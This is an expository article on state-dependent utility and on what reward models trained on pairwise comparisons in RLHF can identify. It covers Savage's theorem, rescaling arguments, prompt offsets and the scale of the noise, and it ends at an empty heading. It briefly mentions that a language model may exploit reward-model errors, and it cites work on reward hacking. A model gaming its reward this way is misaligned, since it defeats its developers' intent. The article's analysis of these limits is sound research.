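# State-dependent utility and what reward models can learn from pairwise comparisons

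## Preferences, states, menus and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on human judgments, most often records of people choosing the better of two responses, and then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on the assumption that one stable score per response explains people's choices, which economists and decision theorists were questioning long before chatbots existed. People may instead have state-dependent utility, meaning that the same outcome is worth more to them in some circumstances than in others. Their choices may also change with the options on offer. Decision theorists have proved results about what such people's choices can and cannot reveal, and these results bear directly on reward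 models.

### Preference, utility and states

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices, while a tradition popular among economists treats the choices themselves as the preference. The distinction matters for reward models because developers hope to learn about people's judgments but collect only their choices.

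Suppose a person can compare any two options in a finite set (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). Then we can assign each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. Such an assignment is a utility function. So far the numbers show only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 would work as well as 1, 2, 300.

Measuring the distances between options takes more than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a traveler who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find out how far apart the three are, we can offer the traveler a lottery between a trip to Cardiff and a trip to Amsterdam, and find the probability of Cardiff at which the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that probability is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's is 0.75, because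 the lottery's expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability) is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok moves to 4, but the traveler's choices don't change. The numbers also can't be used to compare utility between people, because two travelers could make identical choices even if one ranges from misery to bliss over these cities and the other from bad to slightly less bad.

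John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. These are completeness, transitivity and two conditions on how preferences respond to probabilities. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes this theorem as the justification for fitting a single score. He argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions. Circular preferences do violate transitivity. Drift and framing raise a different problem, since they leave it unclear which preferences the theorem should apply to. Having many dimensions doesn't violate any of the conditions if the person can combine them into one consistent ranking.

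Lotteries come with stated probabilities, and most choices don't. Decision theorists handle the rest with states and acts. A state is a fact about the world or the person that affects how good an outcome is and that the chooser or the analyst may not know. An act is a plan that gives an outcome in each state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella is an act: it yields a very comfortable walk if the day stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a fairly comfortable walk either way. The expected utility of an act f is

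U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability the chooser gives to a state, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what the act yields there. In this formula u depends on the outcome alone, as Leonard Savage required in the standard theory of 1954. A state-dependent utility function drops that requirement and gives the same outcome different values in different states. Being handed an umbrella is the same outcome on a wet day and a dry one, but most people would value it more on the wet day.

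A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A menu effect is a change in the relative appeal of two options caused by which other options are offered. For example, a diner may waver between two wines, then choose the more expensive one after the waiter mentions a third that costs even more.

### How developers train a reward model

The RLHF Book, the textbook for Lambert's course, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward responses that score well. RLHF is now only one of the methods used after a language model's initial training. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify,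 such as mathematics. Developers use preference data mainly for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone, clarity and style.

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice between them made by a person called an annotator. Lambert gives a typical case in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter blue light more than other colors, and the other trails off into talk of "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Some collection interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces such answers to a chosen and a rejected response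 before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores. Write x for the prompt, y and y' for the responses, and r(x,y) for the score of y as a response to x. Then

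P(y over y' given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y')))).

If y scores 2 and y' scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that an annotator chooses y is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 3 about 95. Scores of 101 and 100 would also give 73 percent, because the formula contains only the difference. A prompt offset, a number added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, therefore changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the formula as the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two alternatives, so what econometricians know about logit choices also applies here.

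The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, training computes a loss,

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)))) ],

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. When the chosen response is ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31; when it is behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters so as to bring the average loss down. If many annotators judged the same pair and the model is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose each response. A 73–27 split therefore pulls the gap toward 1. The model's parameters are common to all prompts, so it also produces scores for responses that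 no annotator has ever compared.

Those scores then guide the training of the language model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, state the goal as maximizing the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the language model's starting behavior. Without the penalty, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving. The optimal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x,y)/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With τ at 0.5, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response relative to the other by about 7.4. The sizes of the gaps therefore affect the finished system, and a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still push the language model too hard or too little. Direct preference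 optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Identification and estimation error

Whether comparisons can reveal a given feature of people's values is a question of identification. Lewbel (2018) gives a rough test in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics: would we know the quantity we are after if we knew the whole population the data come from? A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, regardless of how much data anyone collects. Two models that predict the same data are observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a feature of a model as identifiable when it is the same in all observationally equivalent versions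 of the model. Some features of a model can be identifiable even if others are not.

Estimation error is a separate problem, which more data reduces. Suppose that 70 percent of all possible annotators would choose y over y'. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true gap between their scores is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a developer asks 100 annotators, the share choosing y will fall between 61 and 79 percent about 95 percent of the time, which puts the estimated gap between 0.45 and 1.3. Asking 10,000 annotators narrows that range to between 0.80 and 0.89. But no number of votes can distinguish scores of 0.85 and 0 from scores of 10.85 and 10, because both pairs predict the same votes.

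Unnoticed failures of identification can do real damage. Lewbel recounts an early case from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward. It was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More price and quantity data from the same market would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong curve. Fixing such a failure requires a different kind of data or a further assumption, and the assumption has to be true. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, by which he means assumptions about how people behave and how the data were generated. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such assumption. If annotators don't choose according to it, training will still produce a score gap, but the gap may not measure what its users think it does.

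### Four ways a choice can depend on circumstances

A user asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe. One response says yes, for most adults who keep to the dose on the packet. The other says the same and warns that the drug can interact dangerously with certain other medicines. Annotators read the question and both responses, then choose one.

Sometimes the prompt shows whether the warning is needed. The warning is clearly useful if the user mentions taking one of those medicines, and unnecessary if the user mentions a pharmacist who has already checked for interactions. A reward model can in principle handle this dependence, because the prompt is part of both the record and the input to r(x,y). It can score the warning high after one prompt and low after another.

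More often the user mentions neither, and the annotator has to guess. Each response is then an act in the decision theorist's sense, with a different result in each state:

| | The user takes no interacting medicine | The user takes an interacting medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Quick and correct reassurance | Reassurance that could lead to harm |
| Answer with warning | Correct reassurance and a caution that doesn't apply | A caution that could prevent harm |

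An annotator who chooses the short answer may think interactions unlikely, or may think them fairly likely but strongly dislike long answers. The choice therefore depends on both beliefs and values. The record describes each outcome only as a piece of text, and the same text is worth more to a user in one state than in the other, so utility over outcomes described this way is state-dependent. The annotator may also be unsure whether the warning is medically correct, which adds further states to the table.

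Annotators also differ from one another, and the same annotator may choose differently on another day. A nurse may look for the warning that an impatient reader resents. Instructions don't always remove these differences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation protocols leave the criteria of judgment underspecified, especially when the annotators are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the choices. One annotator can then judge the painkiller answers on safety and another on brevity, with nothing in the data to show it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the conditions of annotation change a rater's state, and therefore the labels. Anything that affects an annotator's choice but goes unrecorded, such as who is choosing or when, is hidden context. The standard formula has no term for it.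 Liu and colleagues observe that the formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. An evenly split vote on the painkiller answers could mean that everyone finds the choice close, or that two camps disagree sharply.

Finally, the appeal of the warning may depend on which other responses are shown. The warning can look fussy next to the short answer, but it begins to look like a sensible compromise if a third response lists every known side effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites older psychological research in which irrelevant alternatives and the order of presentation influenced people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model excludes such influence. Its extension to larger menus assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of choosing one option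 over another do not depend on what else is on the menu.

The difficulty remains when annotators compare only two responses at a time, because a pair is also a menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a buyer who thinks mainly of speed when comparing cars A and B, of safety when comparing B and C, and of beauty when comparing A and C. This buyer could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that if the context of a choice changes how a person sees an option, a full description of the option should include that context. Preference data include this context, since each record shows which two responses the annotator compared. The reward model leaves it out, because r(x,y) gives the painkiller warning the same score whichever response it was compared with.

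## Proofs about state-dependent utility in decision theory

An annotator's choice between the painkiller answers depends on both beliefs and values. Decision theorists have long asked whether choices can separate the two. Savage's 1954 theorem recovers a person's beliefs from their choices only if outcomes are worth the same to that person in every state, and choices among ordinary acts can never confirm that they are.

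### How Savage derived beliefs from bets

Suppose a person is offered a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if the local team wins, and they choose the bet on rain. We would naturally conclude that they think rain is more likely than a win. Savage generalized this inference. He proved that if a person's preferences among all acts satisfy seven postulates, then they rank acts by expected utility for exactly one probability P and one utility function u, up to the choice of u's zero and unit. P assigns a probability to every event, meaning any set of states.

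Most of the postulates are consistency conditions, including completeness, transitivity, and a rule that a person choosing between two acts must ignore any state in which both give the same outcome. The third and fourth postulates introduce state independence. Under the third, someone who prefers outcome x to outcome y must also prefer x to y given any event, unless the event is null, meaning that what the person would receive in it doesn't affect their choices. Under the fourth, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person bets on. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on the team when the prize is $100 must also choose rain when the prize is $25.

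Sensible people can break the fourth postulate. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, describe someone thinking about life insurance who is more cautious about money that will arrive after their death. A sum of x dollars has utility x if this person lives and √x if they die. Event F has a probability of 1/20 and can happen only if the person lives. Event G has a probability of 1/3 and can happen only if the person dies. When the prize is $100, a bet on F has an expected utility of 5 and a bet on G about 3.3, so the person bets on F. When the prize is $25, the figures are 1.25 and about 1.67, so the person bets on G. An observer who inferred beliefs from these bets would reach contradictory conclusions about which event the person thinks is more likely, although the person's beliefs never changed.

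Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a simpler derivation in 1963, and it shows where the probability comes from. In their version there are finitely many states, and each outcome is a lottery with known chances. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses their order) imply that the person ranks acts by a sum

Σ W(s, f(s)),

with a separate function W(s,·) for each state and no probabilities yet. A further axiom, monotonicity, makes the person rank lotteries the same way in every state that isn't null. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit. So each W(s,·) must equal a common function u times a positive number, plus a constant. Anscombe and Aumann rescaled those positive numbers to add up to 1 and called them the person's probabilities.

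Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that the axioms allow us to read each state's multiplier as the person's probability for that state, but don't make that reading correct. A state may get a large multiplier because the person thinks it is likely, or because outcomes matter more to them in that state.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose a person really does rank acts by

U(f) = Σ p(s) × u(s, f(s)),

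where p is what the person believes and u(s,x) is what outcome x is worth to them in state s. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state, and let K = Σ p(s)k(s). Now define a new probability and a new utility:

q(s) = p(s)k(s)/K and w(s,x) = u(s,x)/k(s).

The new probabilities add up to 1, because we divided by K. When we compute expected utility with the new pair, k(s) cancels in every state:

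Σ q(s) × w(s, f(s)) = Σ [p(s)k(s)/K] × [u(s, f(s))/k(s)] = U(f)/K.

K is the same positive number for every act, so both pairs rank all acts identically. We can also add a constant b(s) to the utility of every outcome in state s. This changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, Σ q(s)b(s), so the ranking stays the same.

When utility can depend on the state, preferences put almost no constraint on which probabilities we can attribute to an agent. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that any probability that gives every state a positive chance can replace p. To reach a target probability q*, we set k(s) = q*(s)/p(s).

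The standard illustration comes from Aumann's 1971 letter to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's telling, Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and Mrs. Smith wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets. Suppose that Smith thinks survival and death equally likely, and that he would enjoy money half as much without her. The top row of the table describes Smith under these assumptions, and the other rows come from the rescaling formula.

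| k if she survives, k if she dies | Belief that she survives | Utility of $x if she survives | Utility of $x if she dies | Expected utility of $100 on survival | Expected utility of $100 on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (the real Smith) | 1/2 | x | x/2 | 50 | 25 |
| 2, 1 | 2/3 | x/2 | x/2 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 9, 1 | 9/10 | x/9 | x/2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1/3 | x | x/4 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

In every row the bet on survival is worth twice as much as the bet on death. More generally, the husband in any row ranks an act that pays $a if she survives and $d if she dies by the quantity 2a + d. So however many of his bets Mrs. Smith observes, she can't learn from them whether he puts her chance of survival at 1/3 or 9/10.

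Smith's bets don't reveal the constants b(s) either. Suppose his wife's death is itself a loss of 1,000 to him, so that $x is worth x/2 − 1,000 if she dies. This lowers the expected utility of every bet by 500, so he bets exactly as before, and his bets don't even show that he wants her to live.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, state that when people can also choose among lotteries, their choices among ordinary acts determine the product of probability and utility, p(s)u(s,x), up to one multiplier common to all states and a separate constant in each. We can therefore learn that a dollar counts twice as much in Smith's decisions if it comes with survival, but not how much of that is due to his beliefs. The only safe inference about his beliefs alone is that he gives some chance to any event whose payoffs affect his choices.

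This is harmless if we only want to predict more bets of the same kind, since every row makes the same predictions. It matters when someone wants to use the belief or the value for another purpose. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. It should have the belts redesigned if people find them uncomfortable, but run an information campaign if people think that only reckless drivers crash. The government can't work out which to do just by observing who wears a seat belt. An annotator who is unsure of the facts presents a similar problem.

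Waiting until the person learns that some states are impossible doesn't help either. Karni and Schmeidler observed in 1991 that if two people start from different rows and both use Bayes' rule to update on the same event, they end up with different probabilities but still make the same choices.

### What counts as a constant outcome

The problem arises even for people who satisfy Savage's postulates, as Smith does. He prefers more money to less whatever happens, and the size of the prize never affects which event he bets on. The theorem therefore applies to him, and it gives the second row, the only one in which money has the same utility in both states. In that row his belief is 2/3, but he actually believes 1/2.

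*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) traces the confusion to the similar terms "state-independent preferences" and "state-independent utility." The first is a pattern in choices, which the third and fourth postulates test for, while the second is a claim about what outcomes are worth to the person. The pattern guarantees that some state-independent utility fits the choices, but that utility may not be the person's own.

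Sometimes more than one state-independent utility fits the same preferences. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016, first published in 1990) shows this with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a euro buys two dollars when it is strong and one dollar when it is weak, and a trader is indifferent between $100 if the euro is strong and $100 if it is weak. If we take a dollar to be worth the same in both states, the trader must give each state a probability of 1/2. The same trader is indifferent between €100 if the euro is strong and €200 if it is weak, because each bet pays the equivalent of $200. If we instead take a euro to be worth the same in both states, the trader must consider the strong state twice as likely as the weak one, which gives it a probability of 2/3.

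Both analyses satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and each yields a probability that is unique only once someone has decided which outcomes stay constant in value. The trader's choices don't settle which outcomes those are. Savage had noticed that the probabilities from his theory could change with how an analyst sets up a simplified model of the decision, which he called a small world. Schervish and colleagues show that this is the same problem, because different setups treat different acts as constant.

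One can still pick a probability by convention. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) choose the one that makes a small gain from the person's current wealth worth the same in every state. For Smith, that probability is 2/3. Under this convention, a classic result in economics still holds, that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return beats that of a safe one. But Karni and Schmeidler say that such a probability need not represent what the person believes, and it can change when the person gets richer.

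### Savage's reply to Aumann

Savage answered Aumann that the case was badly described. Smith's outcomes are things like "$50 and my wife has died", not just sums of money, and once we describe them that way their value no longer varies with the state. Broome's reply about the car buyer is much the same.

Baccelli objects to this redescription for two reasons. First, Savage's theorem needs preferences among all assignments of outcomes to states, so Smith would have to rank an act that yields "$50 and my wife has survived" even in the state where she dies. Most of the new acts are impossible in this way. Second, the redescription removes state dependence by definition. Savage's third and fourth postulates were meant to be conditions that a person might or might not satisfy, but now nobody could violate them through state dependence.

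Tsakas quotes Savage as calling the problem serious and adding, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Asking about hypothetical beliefs

One later proposal is to ask people what they would choose if they held different beliefs. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) supplements a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under a stated probability of each state. An axiom requires the two sets of preferences to be consistent.

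Suppose we ask Smith how he would bet if he thought his wife had an 80 percent chance of surviving. The odds of survival would be 4 to 1, and money is worth twice as much to him if she lives, so he would treat $100 on survival as equal to $800 on death. Dividing this 8 to 1 ratio by the 4 to 1 odds we supplied gives the relative value of money, 2 to 1. In his actual bets, he treats $100 on survival as equal to $200 on death. Dividing that ratio by the relative value of money leaves even odds, so his real belief must be 1/2.

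The method works only if Smith answers as if he held the stated belief. Suppose he can't be that hopeful and answers as if the chance of survival were 2/3. He then equates $100 on survival with $400 on death. Assuming that he used odds of 4 to 1, we wrongly conclude that money is worth the same to him whether he lives or dies, and we report his real belief as 2/3. None of his answers would reveal the mistake. Baccelli reports that in 2000 Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin compared this method with an earlier one by Karni and Schmeidler, and that preferences under a single hypothetical probability are not enough to identify beliefs uniquely.

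The earlier method, in Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 paper, requires more of people, who must rank lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as a 30 percent chance of "she survives and you get $100" and a 70 percent chance of "she dies and you get nothing". Each lottery states the chance of every state, so the person's own beliefs don't affect the rankings, and different lotteries can state different chances. If the rankings obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they give a utility u(s,x) for every pair, with the same zero and unit in all states. A consistency axiom then ties these rankings to ordinary choices. When two acts differ in only one state, the person must order them the same way as two lotteries that differ in the same respect. Then the function W(s,x) from ordinary acts equals c(s)u(s,x) plus a constant, and the person's probability for state s is c(s) divided by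 the sum of all the c's.

This gives us everything we couldn't learn from Smith's bets, including how much he minds his wife's death. It also offers some protection against half-hearted imagining, because a person who quietly adjusted the stated chances would usually violate the independence condition in a way we could see when comparing lotteries with different chances. However, if Smith were so devastated that no amount of money mattered to him after her death, we still couldn't work out the probability he gives it from his preferences, because that probability would only multiply utility differences of zero. We could at least detect that indifference from his preferences over lotteries, whereas his bets alone would look the same as those of a husband who was certain she would live.

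The drawback is that many of the comparisons correspond to no possible choice. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan deciding whether to go to the stadium or watch at home. The fan can easily say which is better given a 15 percent chance of rain. But the theory also requires the fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home in the sunshine, and nobody can choose between those. Karni and Schmeidler admit the difficulty and reply that people do sometimes choose among different probabilities. For example, a traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probable length of their own life. The theorem in Schervish and colleagues also depends on hypothetical acts, in which an outside experiment determines both the state and the prize.

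### Changing the probabilities

The traveler's case suggests another source of data. In work that began in the 1950s, Jacques Drèze proposed using real actions that change the probability of a state, and treating that influence as information. Such influence ordinarily makes a bet less informative. For example, an archer who stands to win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose, so we learn little about the archer's skill from the bet.

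Suppose Smith can hire a better anesthetist, which raises his wife's chance of surviving, and he is offered an extra payment of $100 if she survives and $200 if she dies. Each sum is worth 100 units of utility to him in its state, so the payment's expected utility is 100 whether or not he hires the anesthetist. If the two sums were in any other ratio, the payment would be worth more under one action than under the other. So if we can find a payment whose value doesn't depend on the action, we know which sums he values equally in the two states, and we can then use his ordinary bets to infer how likely he thinks she is to survive.

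In a later and simpler version of the theory, Drèze shows how to compare what the extra payment is worth to Smith in each case from his choices between two lotteries, both decided by a fair coin. In the first, if the coin lands heads, he hires the anesthetist and gets the payment, and if it lands tails, he does neither. In the second, if it lands heads, he hires the anesthetist but gets no payment, and if it lands tails, he gets the payment but doesn't hire the anesthetist. If he is indifferent between the lotteries, the payment is worth the same to him with and without the anesthetist.

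With more states, the actions must produce as many linearly independent lists of state probabilities as there are states, meaning that no list is a weighted combination of the others. Drèze allows new information to supply some of these lists. His example is a sailor who may meet no storm, a storm with minor damage, or a storm that brings down the mast. Taking on crew changes the chance of losing the mast in a storm, and tomorrow's weather forecast changes the chance of a storm. Together they identify the sailor's beliefs and the relative value of money in all three states, though neither would be enough alone. Drèze concedes that people will rarely have so much control or information. The proof also assumes that an action doesn't change the value of money in a given state. This assumption would fail if the anesthetist's bill left Smith short of money only when his wife died.

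Tsakas avoids the need for influence by adding a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a woman's husband is paralyzed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she gives recovery a 90 percent chance. Now suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with a 50 percent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got.

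We can therefore offer her bets on the drug that count only if he recovers. She collects any winnings in the same state, so the value of money there cancels out. Suppose these bets show that she thinks it 80 percent likely that he had the drug if he recovers, and similar bets show 40 percent if he doesn't. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50 percent, because that is how the trial works. If r is her probability of recovery, then

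0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

and r is 0.25. That figure includes the hope that the drug offers. To recover her belief without the trial, Tsakas looks at the case in which he gets the placebo. Recovery on the placebo has a probability of 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05, and the placebo has a probability of 0.5, so she gives him a 10 percent chance. The insurance choice then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Assuming state-independent utility would have given us 90 percent instead of 10.

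Without the known 50 percent, the bets on the drug would fit any r. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The analyst must still assume that the wife has no stake in the drug beyond its effect on recovery, that she accepts the 50 percent, and that the placebo tells her nothing about recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes refute these assumptions but can't verify them.

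### Departures from expected utility

All these methods assume that the person maximizes expected utility, and Mononen proves that this assumption is part of the problem. Many people don't have a single probability for an uncertain event. Economists call this ambiguity. In one common model, the person has a set of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

In Mononen's simplest example, a person buying health insurance considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 and judges each policy by its worst case. If a policy on sale would make them equally well off injured or healthy, they will buy it. If that policy leaves them with $80,000 when injured and $45,000 when healthy, we know that these two outcomes are equally good for them. We could not learn this from an expected-utility maximizer's purchase.

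The rescaling formula shows why the proof works for less extreme cases. Suppose the person's probabilities for a state run from 0.4 to 0.6. Rescaling divides the expected utility under each probability by its own K, and the lowest value will in general move unless all the K's are equal. That requires

0.4k₁ + 0.6k₂ = 0.6k₁ + 0.4k₂,

which holds only if k₁ = k₂. But then the rescaling changes nothing except the unit of utility. Mononen's theorem extends this to any finite number of states and to a broad family of models. Beliefs and relative utilities are identified exactly when the set of probabilities is full-dimensional, meaning that it has some room in every direction. Here the beliefs are the set of probabilities as a whole. Expected utility corresponds to a set with a single point, which has no room at all. In the model just described, the theorem also identifies whether one state is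 better than another. In a more general version, it identifies only differences in utility.

The result uses only ordinary choices among acts, with no imagined beliefs and no influence over events. But if all of a person's probabilities agree about some event, identification again fails for comparisons between that event and its complement. Mononen also notes that Karni found a model outside expected utility in which identification still fails.

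Mononen also corrects Drèze's 1987 theorem on unobserved actions. That theorem required only that the set of probabilities a person can choose from contain enough independent members. Mononen constructs a person who can choose any probability up to 1/2 for a state that is always at least as good as the other. This person always chooses 1/2, so the other probabilities never affect a decision, and the person's choices are those of an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. For the theorem to hold, the probabilities that influence choices must vary.

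### Whether choices can ever be enough

In 2015 Baccelli argued that when the person has no influence over the events, any complete solution must use more than choices. He meant that it would need preferences between outcomes no one could ever choose between, like "$100 and she survived" and "nothing and she died" in Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries.

For expected-utility maximizers choosing among ordinary acts, the rescaling argument proves him right. Baccelli offered a separate argument for people whose preferences visibly vary with the state, such as someone for whom $x is worth x, −x, √x and −√x in four different events. Savage's method needs some comparison that holds across states, and this person's preferences provide none. He thought it unlikely that any theorem could recover such a person's beliefs from choices alone. The rescaling argument already rules this out, because it doesn't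 require the utilities in different states to resemble one another.

The claim is too strong if it is applied to everyone, though. Baccelli withdrew part of it in 2019, arguing that choices can reveal the beliefs of some people who don't maximize expected utility. The proposition he relied on is false. Mononen's counterexample is a person who averages the payoffs in two states, except that when both payoffs are zero, the model uses a probability of 1 for the first state. The model contains two independent probabilities, but the second has no effect because the act is worth zero under either one. Mononen's own theorem avoids the error and supports Baccelli's conclusion.

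That theorem still assumes that the value of an outcome may vary with the state but not with the act that produced it, and no one has found a way to test this restriction with choices alone. Baccelli shows that if value may vary with both, the rescaling problem returns for each act separately and the known solutions fail, including Drèze's and those based on hypothetical lotteries. He adds that a set of probabilities inferred from choices may mix what a person believes with how much they dislike uncertainty, so even a unique set may not measure belief alone.

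His claim therefore needs a small change. Choices always have to be supplemented with something else, but it doesn't have to be a hypothetical preference. It can be a fact about how a drug trial assigns patients, or an assumption about which things a person's values do not depend on. Whoever makes such an assumption has to defend it with something other than the person's choices, because people for whom it is false could make the same choices.

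## Proofs about what comparisons within a prompt determine

A prompt is a state that the annotator can see. This removes one difficulty in Smith's case, because the annotator needs no belief about which prompt has come up. Smith's bets paid out in both states, so they showed that he valued $100 if he survived as much as $200 if he died. But an annotator who compares two responses to one prompt never has to accept a worse response to another prompt in exchange. These comparisons therefore don't determine how the values of responses to different prompts relate, unless the developer adds an assumption.

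### Prompt offsets

Adding an offset c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change the gap between any two of them, so comparisons within a prompt can't distinguish r(x,y) from r(x,y) + c(x). The offset corresponds to the constant b(s) that Smith's bets could not reveal, which is why they didn't show whether he wanted his wife to live. Similarly, an annotator's choice between two painkiller answers doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

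This is harmless when a developer compares two language models by their average scores on the same prompts, because each offset shifts both averages equally. It matters if the developer applies one quality threshold to a whole dataset, or keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring answers regardless of prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, reports average score differences between groups of prompts for seventeen released models.

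### The unit of the scores

Someone who always chose the better response would reveal only the order of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model infers how far apart two responses are in value from how often annotators disagree, treating an even split as a sign that they are close. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that justifies this. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the responses.

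The shape of that distribution affects the result. With logistic noise, a 99–1 vote implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73–27 vote does. With normally distributed noise, which is about as plausible, the ratio is 3.8. We also can't tell from the votes what the noise is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a chooser with a particular kind of random shock to their tastes behaves exactly like one who values some randomness in their own choices.

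The word "standard" is a further assumption, since it makes the noise equally large for every prompt. Suppose instead that each prompt has its own noise level q(x):

P(y over y' given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y')] / q(x))).

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices now identify only the gap divided by q(x). If we multiply both the gap and the noise by five, every probability stays the same. With k(x) = 1/q(x), we can learn the product of k(x) and the gap, but neither factor separately. Smith's bets similarly revealed only the product of probability and utility, but those products had one multiplier common to all states, whereas here each prompt has its own.

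The effect can be large. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people label a pair correctly 90 percent of the time. If the noise doubles, their accuracy falls to 75 percent, just as it would if the gap had halved.

Asking annotators how much better a response is could help, provided they answer in known units. Suppose 73 percent say that y is better than y', which means the gap divided by the noise is 1. If 50 percent say that y is better by at least one unit, the gap and the noise must both be 1. If 62 percent say so, both must be 2. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, for known margins to settle the scale, it must be impossible to write every margin as the difference between two numbers, one attached to each response. Otherwise, the scores can absorb the margins, and the scale remains undetermined.

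A single comparison always fails this condition, and most prompts in the data Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair of responses. Labels such as "slightly better" also have no known units. The researchers therefore estimate the noise by pooling many prompts, and they warn that their estimate may reflect task difficulty or errors in their auxiliary models as well as annotators' uncertainty.

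### Effects on the trained language model

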